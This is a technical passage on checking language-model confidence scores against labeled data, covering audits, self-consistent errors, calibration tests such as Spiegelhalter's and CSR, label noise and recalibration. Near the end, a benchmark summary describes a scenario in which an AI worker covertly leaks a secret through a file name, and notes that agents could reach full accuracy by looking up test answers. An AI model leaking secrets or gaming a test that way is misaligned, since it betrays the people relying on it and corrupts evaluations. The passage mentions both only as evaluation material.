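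Dey and colleagues look for hidden subgroups by testing whether residuals, which are outcomes minus scores, average zero within groups defined by features other than the score. In the minutes-and-hours example, the residual averages −0.8 on the confused answers, +0.2 on the others, and zero overall. In simulations, one half of the answers was right more often than its confidence implied and the other half less often, by the same amount at each score. The table shows how often the audit detected the difference.

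| Hidden error in each half | 100 labeled prompts | 500 | 2,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 points | 13% | 44% | 98% |
| 10 points | 36% | 97% | 100% |
| 20 points | 95% | 100% | 100% |

A test that used only the scores raised an alarm about 5% of the time throughout, which is its false-alarm rate. The audit was given the right subgroups, so an operator who has to guess which features matter would likely get worse results.

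In real data, the audit found an unanticipated group of 510 answers from a Qwen model. Their mean confidence was 92%, but only six were right. Nearly all 510 were 1,024 tokens long, the maximum the software allowed. Dey and colleagues read 20 of the long answers and found that every one had been cut off before reaching a final answer. Discovering that length mattered required labels, but an operator can catch these answers without labels by checking their length.

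Adjusting confidence scores can reduce their squared error without improving the decisions an operator makes with them. Suppose reviewing an answer carries a loss of c and accepting a wrong one carries a loss of 1. The operator should then accept an answer when its chance of being wrong is at most c, so the confidence threshold is 1 − c. At c = 0.10, the threshold is 0.90. When Dey and colleagues adapted Qwen's scores to harder mathematics problems, the highest score fell from 0.900015 to 0.899516, just below the threshold, and the share of answers accepted fell from 73% to zero.

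For a Llama model, the same kind of adaptation did lower squared error by 0.006, but it also sent every answer to review at that cost. In a separate comparison, the operator could use the same labels to choose a threshold on either the original or the repaired scores. The original scores gave a lower average cost in 23 of 24 settings. An order-preserving repair adds no information about which answers are wrong, so an operator who only needs a threshold may do better to fit it directly to the original scores.

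### Wrong answers that a model repeats

Some errors are hard to detect because the model gives the same wrong answer every time. A model that assigns 97% probability to one of four options and 1% to each of the others is equally consistent whether that option is right or wrong.

Yax, Palminteri and Oudeyer (2026), in *LLMs learn different forms of metacognition*, studied whether training can teach models to tell these cases apart. They trained ten open-weight models to predict their own accuracy on a multiple-choice question before answering it. Accuracy here means the probability that the model assigns to the right option. They compared the predictions with the model's consistency,

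consistency = 1 − H / log M,

where M is the number of options and H is the entropy of the probabilities assigned to them. Consistency is 0 if the model spreads its probability evenly and 1 if it puts everything on one option. In the example it is 0.88 whichever option gets the 97%.

Training raised the correlation between confidence and accuracy on held-out topics from 0.04, for verbalized confidence, to 0.73. But on science and medical questions, the trained confidence followed consistency more closely than accuracy. For Qwen3.5-9B on medical questions, the trained confidence had a correlation of 0.94 with consistency and 0.81 with accuracy. The model gave high confidence to many questions on which its accuracy was close to zero, because it reliably chose the same wrong option. It never predicted an accuracy below 25%, the rate for random guessing.

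By contrast, when Qwen3.5-9B was trained on arithmetic and tested on a held-out kind of multiplication, its confidence correlated 0.99 with accuracy and 0.84 with consistency. The held-out problems closely resembled the training problems, so the model could learn how well it does on that kind of question. When models trained on arithmetic were tested on science and medicine, their confidence followed consistency again. Across all the data, the further a question was from the training questions, the closer confidence was to consistency.

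Yax and colleagues suggest that a model has no direct access to the truth, so it may be unable to distinguish a firmly held false belief from a true one. Their study covers small models that answered without reasoning, and a correlation of 0.81 with accuracy is still useful. The weakness affects only consistent errors. A developer can close the gap between mean confidence and accuracy by rescaling the scores, but consistent wrong answers will still get the same confidence as consistent right ones.

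*Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (2026) found a similar pattern in untrained confidence, which better predicted whether a model would commit to an answer than whether the answer was right.

Larger models don't necessarily make fewer of these errors. In *Too Consistent to Detect*, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) sampled 15 more answers to each question a model got wrong, and counted the error as self-consistent if all 15 had the same meaning as the original answer. Across nine Qwen and Llama models, the larger ones made far fewer inconsistent errors but about as many self-consistent ones, or slightly more. For Llama-3.1-8B on science questions, a detector based on disagreement between samples had an AUROC of 0.88 for inconsistent errors but only 0.46, worse than chance, for self-consistent ones.

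Reasoning makes it more likely that two wrong answers to the same problem match. Althoubi tested two Qwen3 models on five benchmarks with reasoning on and off, and the chance of a match was higher with reasoning in all ten comparisons. For the smaller model on the mathematics problems of MATH-500, it rose from 0.38 to 0.51. Reasoning also reduced the share of problems that a model usually got wrong from 37% to 14% on average. An operator therefore sees fewer errors with reasoning on, but repeated sampling is less likely to expose the ones that remain.

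Verbalized confidence may catch some errors that repeated sampling misses. Meyer, Rossi and colleagues (2026), in *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models*, asked two models 100 trivia questions. All three extra samples agreed with the wrong answer in four of one model's nine errors and two of the other's eight. Verbalized confidence had AUROCs of 0.96 and 0.94, compared with 0.77 and 0.79 for agreement among samples. With so few errors, this is weak evidence that the result would hold elsewhere.

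On multiple-choice questions, an operator can also shuffle the options. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) found that GPT-4.1 gave a confident wrong answer to every person who ran the test on 28% of the GPQA science questions in the paper's sample. Some of the agreement on this benchmark came from a preference for certain option letters, and shuffling the options lowered accuracy. If a model keeps choosing "B" after the options have moved, its consistency is weak evidence that it knows the answer.

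A second model is more useful when the first repeatedly gives the same wrong answer, which is called a self-consistent error. Tan and colleagues found that Llama-3.1-70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6% of the questions where Qwen2.5-14B made self-consistent errors. On science questions, a trained detector's AUROC for Llama-3.1-8B's self-consistent errors rose from 0.79 to 0.87 when the detector also used a second model's internal activity. The two models may still share some errors, which only a check against an outside source would reveal.

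### A few very confident errors

Averages are poor at revealing rare events. Suppose a calibrated model answers 1,000 questions with scores in the same proportions as the earlier 200, and then gives five more answers at 0.99, all wrong.

| | 1,000 answers | With the five errors |
|---|---|---|
| Mean confidence | 0.850 | 0.851 |
| Standard deviation | 0.132 | 0.132 |
| Accuracy | 85.0% | 84.6% |
| Mean gap | 0 | +0.5 points |
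| Mean confidence on wrong answers | 0.733 | 0.742 |
| Wrong answers at 0.99 | 0 | 5 |

Even with every answer labeled, a gap of half a point is well within the roughly two points that chance would explain. Yet these five answers are the ones an operator is most likely to accept without checking. If each costs $10,000, the total is $50,000.

Some researchers report confidence on wrong answers separately. In *LLMs Should Express Uncertainty Explicitly* (2026), Llama-3-8B gave a confidence above 0.5 to 85% of its wrong answers on a set of multi-step questions, and its mean confidence on wrong answers was 0.82. After training, these figures fell to 13% and 0.34. Measuring confidence on wrong answers is a good way to find a widespread problem, but in the table, five errors among 155 also barely change the mean on wrong answers. Counting the errors at the very top of the confidence scale is more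 sensitive.

Labeling answers at random is a slow way to find these five, because a random sample of 100 of the 1,005 answers has about a 59% chance of containing none of them. Labeling every answer with a reported confidence of 0.99 would find all five. But a saturated model gives nearly every answer top confidence, so this would mean labeling almost all of them.

Accepting a perfectly calibrated model's high-confidence answers can still be risky, because calibration does not account for the cost of errors. At a calibrated confidence of 0.99, one answer in 100 is wrong. If an error costs $10,000, accepting such an answer costs $100 on average, so a $20 review is worthwhile. By the threshold rule above, c is 0.002, and the operator should accept only answers with a confidence of at least 0.998.

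### A decline offset by easier questions

A model can get worse while its overall accuracy and mean confidence stay the same, if users ask easier questions. Suppose a model is calibrated on both easy and hard questions in March. By April, an update has made it less accurate on both, and its confidence has fallen to match, but users are asking more easy questions.

| | March | April |
|---|---|---|
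| Share of easy questions | 50% | 83.3% |
| Confidence and accuracy on easy questions | 95% | 90% |
| Confidence and accuracy on hard questions | 75% | 60% |
| Overall mean confidence | 85% | 85% |
| Overall accuracy | 85% | 85% |
| Standard deviation of confidence | 0.10 | 0.11 |

The mean gap and ECE are zero in both months, and the spread has hardly moved, so the decline doesn't show in any of them. The operator can detect it by measuring accuracy on easy and hard questions separately, reweighting the April results to the March mix, or running the same labeled test set in both months. With the March mix of half easy and half hard questions, the updated model would be right 75% of the time, 10 points less than in March.

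In this example, confidence fell along with accuracy. When it doesn't, a mean gap of zero may disappear if the mix of questions changes. *Beyond Confidence* asked a GPT model to rate the effort a task would take, as one way of estimating the model's chance of success. These estimates were 1.5 points above the model's accuracy on standard tasks and 25.7 points above it on hard ones.

*Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026) found the same dependence in models that recommend items from a catalog, where an item counts as correct if the catalog contains it. Each model's mean confidence stayed roughly constant, at about 73% for Claude and 85% for Mistral, while accuracy varied by 60 points between catalogs. Whether a model was overconfident or underconfident therefore depended on the catalog, and a match between its mean confidence and accuracy on one catalog would be no reason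 to expect a match on another.

The table lists each failure with the check most likely to find it.

| Failure | What the mean and spread show | What detects it |
|---|---|---|
| Overconfidence and underconfidence cancel out | Mean equals accuracy, spread looks normal | ECE, or a slope far from 1 |
| Confidence is inverted | The same as for a calibrated model | A negative slope, or AUROC below 0.5 |
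| Errors concentrate in a subgroup | The same as for a calibrated model | Accuracy by topic, answer length or other features |
| The model repeats wrong answers | Often high confidence, with no sign of which answers are wrong | Labels, or a second model from another family |
| A few confident errors are very costly | Almost no change | Labels for the highest scores, with errors weighted by cost |
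| Easier questions offset a decline | Same mean, similar spread | Accuracy by difficulty, or a fixed labeled test set |

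## How to validate a confidence flag against ground truth

Testing whether a confidence flag works requires labels. The operator measures the gap between a model's confidence and its accuracy on a task, repeats this across many models and tasks, and counts how often the flag gives the right warning.

Mbacke, Belbahri and Loaiza-Ganem (2026), in *Improved Confidence Estimates for Black-Box Large Language Models*, argue that anyone deploying a confidence score must first evaluate it on labeled data from the task. They also use such data to train a predictor of correctness that outperforms the raw scores. An operator who does both should train on one part of the data and evaluate on the rest, because testing a predictor on its own training data overstates its performance.

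### Collecting the labels

Before labeling anything, the operator should write down the model version, the prompt, the task and the confidence threshold for accepting an answer. If the operator instead tries 20 thresholds afterwards and reports the best one, that threshold's measured performance will be partly due to chance.

The next step is to draw answers at random from real use. The labels an operator already has often come from a review queue, which contains only low-confidence answers. Suppose the operator of model B, which reported the same 200 scores as before and got half of the answers right, reviews everything below 0.90. This yields labels for 100 answers but misses the 40 errors that model B made at 0.95. An operator who wants more labels for a rare kind of question can oversample it and correct for this with weights. If one in 10 legal questions and one in 50 other questions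 are labeled, each labeled legal answer counts as 10 answers and each other labeled answer counts as 50.

Answers to the same prompt often share a mistake, so they provide less information than the same number of answers to different prompts. Dey and colleagues therefore treat prompts, not answers, as their sampling units. If each prompt has K answers whose errors have correlation ρ, the variance of an average over all the answers is 1 + (K − 1)ρ times what it would be if the answers were independent. With four answers per prompt and a correlation of 0.5, the variance is 2.5 times as large, so 400 labeled answers give an average only as precise as 160 independent ones would.

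The operator should then remove refusals and any confidence values that software filled in, and report how many were removed. The graders should not see the model's confidence, because it might influence them. A second grader should mark a random part of the sample, and someone should settle the disagreements by hand.

### The mean gap and its margin of error

The mean gap averages confidence minus correctness over the labeled answers, so with n labels its standard error is

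SE = SD(C − Y) / √n.

If the 200 scores are calibrated, the variance of C − Y equals the expected Brier score of 0.11, so the standard deviation is about 0.33. For a 95% interval of plus or minus 5 points, the operator needs

n = (1.96 × 0.33 / 0.05)² ≈ 170 labels.

This calculation assumes calibration. For model B, the standard deviation is 0.49, so the same precision takes more than twice as many labels.

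| Margin of error | Labels if calibrated | Labels for model B |
|---|---|---|
| ±10 points | 42 | 91 |
| ±5 points | 170 | 365 |
| ±2 points | 1,060 | 2,280 |

The formula is unreliable when a sample contains almost no errors. If a model reports 0.97 on every answer and is right 97% of the time, the formula gives a sample size of only 45 labels. About a quarter of the time, all 45 answers will be right, so every difference will be −0.03, the standard deviation will be zero, and the interval will have no width. An exact binomial calculation better reflects the remaining uncertainty. With 45 right answers out of 45, the lower 95% confidence bound on accuracy is 93.6%, so the model could still be overconfident by about 3 points.

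The same labels also give the slope, AUROC and a reliability diagram, which plots accuracy against confidence for each group of similar scores. Calibrated groups lie on the diagonal. With all 200 of model B's answers labeled, the mean gap is +35 points, give or take 7, and the slope is 0.86. Model B's scores are therefore far too high but spaced about right. The diagram should include the number of answers and an uncertainty interval for each group, since accuracy among 40 answers at 0.60 can easily be 15 points off by chance.

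The last step is to check the results for subgroups. The operator should choose the subgroups in advance, because testing 20 independent subgroups at the 5% level gives a 64% chance of at least one false alarm. A surprising result in an unplanned subgroup needs to be confirmed with fresh labels.

### Spiegelhalter's test and the Calibrated Size Ratio

A mean gap near zero can hide errors in opposite directions. The statistician David Spiegelhalter proposed a test in 1986 that catches many of these cases by asking whether the Brier score is higher than calibration would allow. If an answer with confidence c is right with probability c, its squared error averages c(1 − c). The actual squared error differs from this by

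(c − y)² − c(1 − c) = (2c − 1)(c − y).

The test adds up these differences and divides by the standard deviation that the sum would have under calibration:

z = Σ (2cᵢ − 1)(cᵢ − yᵢ) / √( Σ (2cᵢ − 1)² cᵢ(1 − cᵢ) ).

If the model is calibrated and the sample is large, z lies between −1.96 and 1.96 about 95% of the time.

Model C, whose mean gap was zero, got 15 fewer answers right than expected at 0.95 confidence, one more at 0.85, and 14 more at 0.60. The numerator is 15 × 0.9 − 1 × 0.7 − 14 × 0.2 = 10 and the denominator is 2.8. This gives a z of about 3.5, so the test detects the miscalibration that the mean gap missed.

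Spiegelhalter's test can also miss miscalibration. If a model with the same 200 scores got 88, 60 and 24 answers right, z would be exactly zero although its ECE would be 0.08. Answers with a score of 0.50 don't affect z. A positive z indicates overconfidence only when the scores are above 0.50. Below 0.50 the sign reverses, so a model that reports 25% and is right more often than that gets a positive z even though it is underconfident.

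Martin-Maroto, Abderrahaman-Elena and de Polavieja (2026), in *Beyond ECE*, introduce a statistic that gives much more weight to confident errors. Their Calibrated Size Ratio (CSR) is

CSR = (1/N) × Σ 1 / (1 − cᵢ), summed over the wrong answers.

Each wrong answer is weighted by 1/(1 − confidence), which is 2.5 at a confidence of 0.60, 20 at 0.95 and 100 at 0.99. The sum of these weights divided by the total number of answers, right and wrong, averages 1 for a calibrated model. If this ratio is 10, a calibrated model would need ten times as many answers, on average, to reach the same sum.

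Subtracting 1 from the CSR gives the average of (cᵢ − yᵢ) / (1 − cᵢ). The CSR fits the same formula as Spiegelhalter's test, but weights each gap cᵢ − yᵢ by 1/(1 − cᵢ) instead of 2cᵢ − 1. Using a weight of 1 tests the mean gap. The table compares the three tests on models B and C and on the earlier case of 1,000 calibrated answers followed by five wrong ones at 0.99 confidence.

| | z for the mean gap | z for Spiegelhalter's test | z for the CSR |
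|---|---|---|---|
| Model B | 14.9 | 17.7 | 18.4 |
| Model C | 0 | 3.5 | 5.4 |
| 1,000 calibrated answers plus five errors at 0.99 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 4.5 |

Only the CSR flags the five very confident errors, because it depends heavily on a few answers. This also makes it sensitive to the shape of the score distribution. Martin-Maroto and colleagues simulated 1,000 answers at a time with ten shapes of confidence distribution and several kinds of miscalibration. In one kind of miscalibration, accuracy at confidence c was 1 − √(1 − c), so answers at 0.90 were right 68% of the time. The last column of the table shows how often the CSR exceeded 1 by more than three standard deviations.

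| Shape of the scores | Mean confidence | Accuracy | Detected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evenly spread from 0.8 to 1 | 90% | 70% | 100% |
| Bell-shaped around 0.7 | 70% | 46% | 100% |
| Evenly spread from 0 to 1 | 50% | 33% | 96% |
| Crowded near 1 on a logarithmic scale | 93% | 86% | 79% |
| Clusters near 0 and near 1 | 50% | 38% | 30% |
| Skewed, with about a fifth above 0.99 | 86% | 69% | 26% |

In the last row, the CSR missed a 17-point gap in about three quarters of the runs. The mean-gap test would almost never miss it, because with 1,000 answers, 17 points is more than 17 standard errors. The CSR's standard deviation depends on the odds c/(1 − c) of every answer, right or wrong. One answer at 0.9999 adds as much to the variance as 526 answers at 0.95. More data doesn't necessarily help, since the average standard deviation for calibrated scores of this skewed shape was 11.7 with 100 answers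 and 10.1 with 100,000.

When accuracy was half of confidence, the CSR detected overconfidence in at least 99% of runs for every shape. Martin-Maroto and colleagues call its sensitivity near-perfect, which is true for overconfidence this severe but not for the milder overconfidence in the table. They also convert z into a "risk probability". A value of 99% means that a calibrated model would produce a ratio that high about 1% of the time, not that the model has a 99% chance of being overconfident.

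The CSR is undefined when a confidence is exactly 1, which is a serious drawback for language models that often report 100%. The operator has to replace 1 with a slightly lower value, and a wrong answer then counts as 200 if that value is 0.995 but as 10,000 if it is 0.9999. For saturated scores, the mean gap and a separate count of errors at 100% are easier to interpret.

### Why ECE is never quite zero

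ECE averages absolute gaps, so random errors in different bins cannot cancel. In a bin of nₖ answers with confidence c, a calibrated model's observed accuracy differs from c by about 0.8 × √(c(1 − c)/nₖ) on average. For the 200 scores, this is 1.7 percentage points at 0.95, 3.7 at 0.85 and 6.2 at 0.60. A calibrated model with these scores would therefore have an average ECE of about 0.03. With 50 labels in the same proportions, the average would be about 0.06.

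An operator can simulate the ECE that a perfectly calibrated model would show by chance. Each simulation keeps the actual scores, randomly marks each answer right or wrong using its score as the probability of being right, and calculates ECE with the usual bins. After several hundred repetitions, the operator finds the value that only 5% of the simulated results exceed. An observed ECE below that value is compatible with calibration.

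In *Recalibrating a Typed-Decision Model in an Afternoon*, Khan and Misri (2026) validated a confidence flag against ground truth for Laya, a model that reads a text and gives a probability to each option on a list, such as support ticket categories. They used 1,065 synthetic questions in four groups and ran 300 simulations for each group.

| Type of question | Answers | Accuracy | Mean confidence | Mean gap | ECE | Simulated 95% limit |
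|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choice of 3–5 options | 681 | 68.7% | 63.3% | −5.4 points | 0.054 | 0.052 |
| Choice of 11 or more | 270 | 72.2% | 94.7% | +22.5 points | 0.225 | 0.036 |
| Score with 3–5 levels | 89 | 58.4% | 66.7% | +8.3 points | 0.137 | 0.138 |
| Yes or no | 25 | 96.0% | 84.3% | −11.7 points | 0.154 | 0.195 |

Laya was underconfident in the first group and overconfident in the second. The gaps in the other two groups could be due to chance. The yes-or-no questions had a larger gap than the first group, but 25 answers are too few to rule out chance.

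The first group barely exceeds its limit, which is weak evidence on its own. The mean gap is stronger evidence. If the model were calibrated, the gap's standard error would be at most √(0.633 × 0.367 / 681), or 1.8 points, so a gap of −5.4 points is about three standard errors from zero. When all the errors in a group go in the same direction, the signed gap is a more sensitive test than ECE.

ECE was 0.073 with the four groups combined, about half the groups' average of 0.143, because the errors of the two largest groups partly canceled out. Grouping by question type was also too coarse, because within the first group Laya was underconfident by 22 points on Japanese questions and overconfident by 15 points on Arabic ones.

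### Counting errors as well as answers

Some questions about confidence concern only the wrong answers, so the number of errors limits what a sample can establish. Cacioli calculated how many errors the screen needs to certify blanket confidence, meaning high confidence on nearly every error. It needs 35 errors if all of them have high confidence, 71 if 97% do, and 139 if 95% do.

A model that is right 95% of the time makes 35 errors in about 700 answers and 139 in about 2,800. At 99% accuracy, the same numbers of errors take about 3,500 and 13,900 answers. Ten of the 20 frontier models that Cacioli screened made fewer than 35 errors on 452 questions, which was too few for the screen to certify blanket confidence in any of them.

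Cacioli also simulated a model that keeps a random 97% of its answers, right or wrong. The screen classified it as Invalid in 30% of runs with 40 errors and 91% of runs with 150 errors. For a model that kept 85% of its right answers and 95% of its wrong ones, the figures were 40% and 92%.

Cacioli tested how stable the real verdicts were by screening 1,000 random halves of each model's answers. Only 6 of the 20 models received the same verdict as on the full set in at least 90% of the halves. Gemma 3 1B received the same verdict in 27% of them. The unstable models were close to a threshold or had made few errors, so an operator can often predict instability from the error count and the width of the intervals.

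The precision of an AUROC estimate also depends on the number of wrong answers. By a standard approximation, an AUROC of 0.70 has a 95% margin of error of about 0.14 with 10 wrong answers out of 200, and about 0.07 with 40 out of 800.

### Testing the flag itself

A flag applies to a whole set of answers, so one model on one task counts as a single case, however many answers it includes. For each model-task pair, the operator records whether the flag went off and whether the labels show overconfidence, defined, for example, as mean confidence exceeding accuracy by more than 5 points. If the uncertainty interval around a pair's gap includes that threshold, the pair should count as undecided.

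The earlier results for four OpenAI models on grade-school arithmetic and Humanity's Last Exam provide eight model-test pairs. By this definition, all four models were overconfident on the exam and none on arithmetic. A flag that goes off when mean confidence exceeds 90% would catch o1 and o3-mini on the exam but miss o4-mini and o3. It would also raise false alarms for o1, o3-mini and o4-mini on arithmetic. Eight pairs from one family of models, on one very easy and one very hard test, are far too few to estimate the flag's error rates, but they are enough to rule out relying on it without further testing.

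The operator should set the flag's thresholds on some pairs and measure misses and false alarms on others. Khan and Misri's results illustrate why. They used four fifths of their data to choose a confidence cut-off for Laya's recalibrated scores that kept errors among accepted answers to 10%. On the remaining fifth, the error rate averaged 10.5%, and the overall rate exceeded 10% in all ten splits of the data.

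The test pairs should also involve new models and new tasks. If o3's results on one exam help set the threshold, its results on a similar exam are a weak test. Khan and Misri repeated their correction on 33 versions of the model. It improved calibration for 31 versions when the test questions were drawn at random from the same pool as the questions used to fit it, but for only 21 when they came from a set not used in fitting.

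Estimating a flag's error rates takes many pairs. If a flag catches 16 of 20 overconfident pairs, its hit rate is 80%, but the 95% interval runs from 58% to 92%. At 170 labels per pair, 40 pairs require 6,800 labels. Benchmarks with answer keys can supply most of these labels with little effort, but the test pairs should also include the operator's own tasks.

Even a well-measured flag can give mostly wrong warnings if overconfidence is rare. Suppose it catches 80% of overconfident pairs and goes off for 20% of the others. If a share p of all pairs is overconfident, the share of warnings that are correct is

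0.80p / (0.80p + 0.20(1 − p)).

| Overconfident pairs out of 100 | Correct warnings | False alarms | Share of warnings that are correct | Share of unflagged pairs that are overconfident |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 8 | 18 | 31% | 3% |
| 50 | 40 | 10 | 80% | 20% |
| 80 | 64 | 4 | 94% | 50% |

An operator should test the flag on a mix of models and tasks like the one it will monitor, because the flag's reliability depends on how common overconfidence is in that mix. Among small models on hard questions, where overconfidence is common, a warning is usually right, but the absence of one is weak evidence that a model is not overconfident. Among accurate models on easy questions, a model without a warning is usually not overconfident, and the warnings themselves are less reliable. The hit and false-alarm rates can also change, since accurate models' confidence is justifiably high and narrowly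 spread.

### When the labels are wrong or disputed

Random grading errors make accurate models look overconfident. If a grader marks 5% of right answers wrong and 5% of wrong answers right, a calibrated model with 95% accuracy appears to have 90.5% accuracy, so it looks overconfident by 4.5 points. At 50% accuracy, the two kinds of error cancel out.

Khan and Misri's labels came from a language model, so they had a second model label the same 1,065 questions. The labels matched on 1,028 of them, and leaving out the other 37 changed the groups' average ECE only from 0.143 to 0.138. The two models could still share some mistakes. Khan and Misri had also already dropped questions that the first model labeled differently on two passes, and real users ask unclear questions like these too.

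Annotators sometimes disagree because a question has no single answer. Suppose 60 of 100 annotators answer "yes" to each of a set of questions, and a model answers "yes" to each with 60% confidence. The model looks underconfident by 40 points when graded against the majority label, because all its answers match, but it is perfectly calibrated as a predictor of what a randomly chosen annotator would answer. Before grading, the operator has to decide whether "correct" means matching the majority or matching a randomly chosen annotator.

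Dogah (2026), in *Temperature Scaling Is Not Enough*, compared models calibrated to single labels with models calibrated to the distribution of human answers, using photographs with about 51 labels each and pairs of sentences with 100 judgments each on whether one follows from the other. The models calibrated to single labels matched the human distribution less well in all nine combinations of model and dataset. The average difference in Brier score was 0.079 for language and 0.003 for photographs. This result is expected, because Dogah scored both versions against the distribution that one of them was fitted to. The sizes of the differences are more informative, although the two versions were also fitted on different examples and the study covers only small, older models.

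### Tests with known probabilities

Simulated tasks can avoid the problem of uncertain labels. *ProbabilityBench* (Dai, Tang and colleagues, 2026) uses three artificial worlds in which the exact probability of each outcome is known. A model reads a memo containing only part of the information that determines the outcome, then estimates the probability.

In one scenario, an AI worker may have leaked a secret letter by putting it at a certain position in a file name. Half of the workers do this, and the rest use random letters. Suppose a memo narrows the secret to eight letters, and the letter at that position is one of them. This match is certain if the worker leaked the secret and has probability 8/26 otherwise, so the probability of a leak is 1 / (1 + 8/26), or 76.5%. An evaluator can compare a model's estimate directly with this number, without finding out whether the worker leaked the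 secret.

Evaluators can also use such tasks to test their own tools. Dai and colleagues submitted the exact probabilities as if they were a model's estimates and measured multicalibration error, which is the largest calibration error across many subgroups. The true error is zero, but the measured error was positive at every sample size they tried, in both worlds where they ran this test. An operator can run the same check on a validation program before trusting its results on a real model.

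Ground truth can mislead when a model has access to the answers. In the benchmark, agents with access to the test answers could reach 100% accuracy by looking them up, but their accuracy measured against the exact probabilities stayed below the maximum achievable from the memos. If a real benchmark's answers have leaked into a model's training data, measured accuracy is also too high, and overconfidence on new questions can go unnoticed. The memos follow fixed templates, so good calibration on them does not establish good calibration on an operator's own questions.

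### Adopting a correction and checking again

Validation often ends with a proposal to recalibrate the confidence scores. RADAR, the framework from Dey and colleagues, keeps the original scores unless held-out labels provide enough evidence that the recalibrated scores have a lower squared error. A model's estimates of correctness cannot replace those labels. In one simulation, recalibration raised the squared error by 0.0004, but a biased predictor of correctness made it appear to fall by 0.0028. Correcting that estimate with labels recovered the true difference almost exactly.

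The rule works like a series of bets by an imaginary gambler, who starts with one unit and bets on each labeled prompt that the new score will have the smaller squared error. If the new scores are no better, the gambler's expected wealth never rises above one unit, so the chance of ending with 20 units or more is at most 5%. The operator adopts the new scores only if the gambler's final wealth reaches 20 units, or 20 times the number of candidates if there are several. If every bet increased the gambler's wealth by 5%, reaching 20 units would take 62 prompts.

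In 47,400 replays on real data, this rule adopted better scores 43% of the time, compared with 15% for an older method based on confidence intervals. Neither figure is high, because proving a small improvement takes many labels. The operator should also compare the cost of errors and reviews under the old and new scores.

A validation result applies only to the conditions it was obtained under, so validation needs to be repeated after any change to the model version, the prompt, the confidence scale or the software that reads or grades replies. In the peer-review world of *ProbabilityBench*, adding 50 labeled examples to the prompt roughly doubled the average error of GPT-5.6 Luna's probabilities, though the effect varied between runs. Khan and Misri recommend recalibrating after any retraining or change in the source or template of the texts. When they put the texts in capital letters, Laya's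 accuracy fell from 68% to 50% and the groups' average ECE rose from 0.17 to 0.26. A correction fitted on the normal texts lowered that ECE to 0.169, and one fitted on the capitalized texts lowered it to 0.116.

Questions can get harder and correct answers can change without any visible change in the software, but labeling a small random sample each month can catch the larger effects. With 50 labels and a standard deviation of 0.33, the mean gap has a margin of error of 9 points, and combining three months reduces it to about 5. The flag itself needs to be validated again when the operator starts monitoring different kinds of models or tasks, because its error rates and the share of overconfident pairs may have changed.
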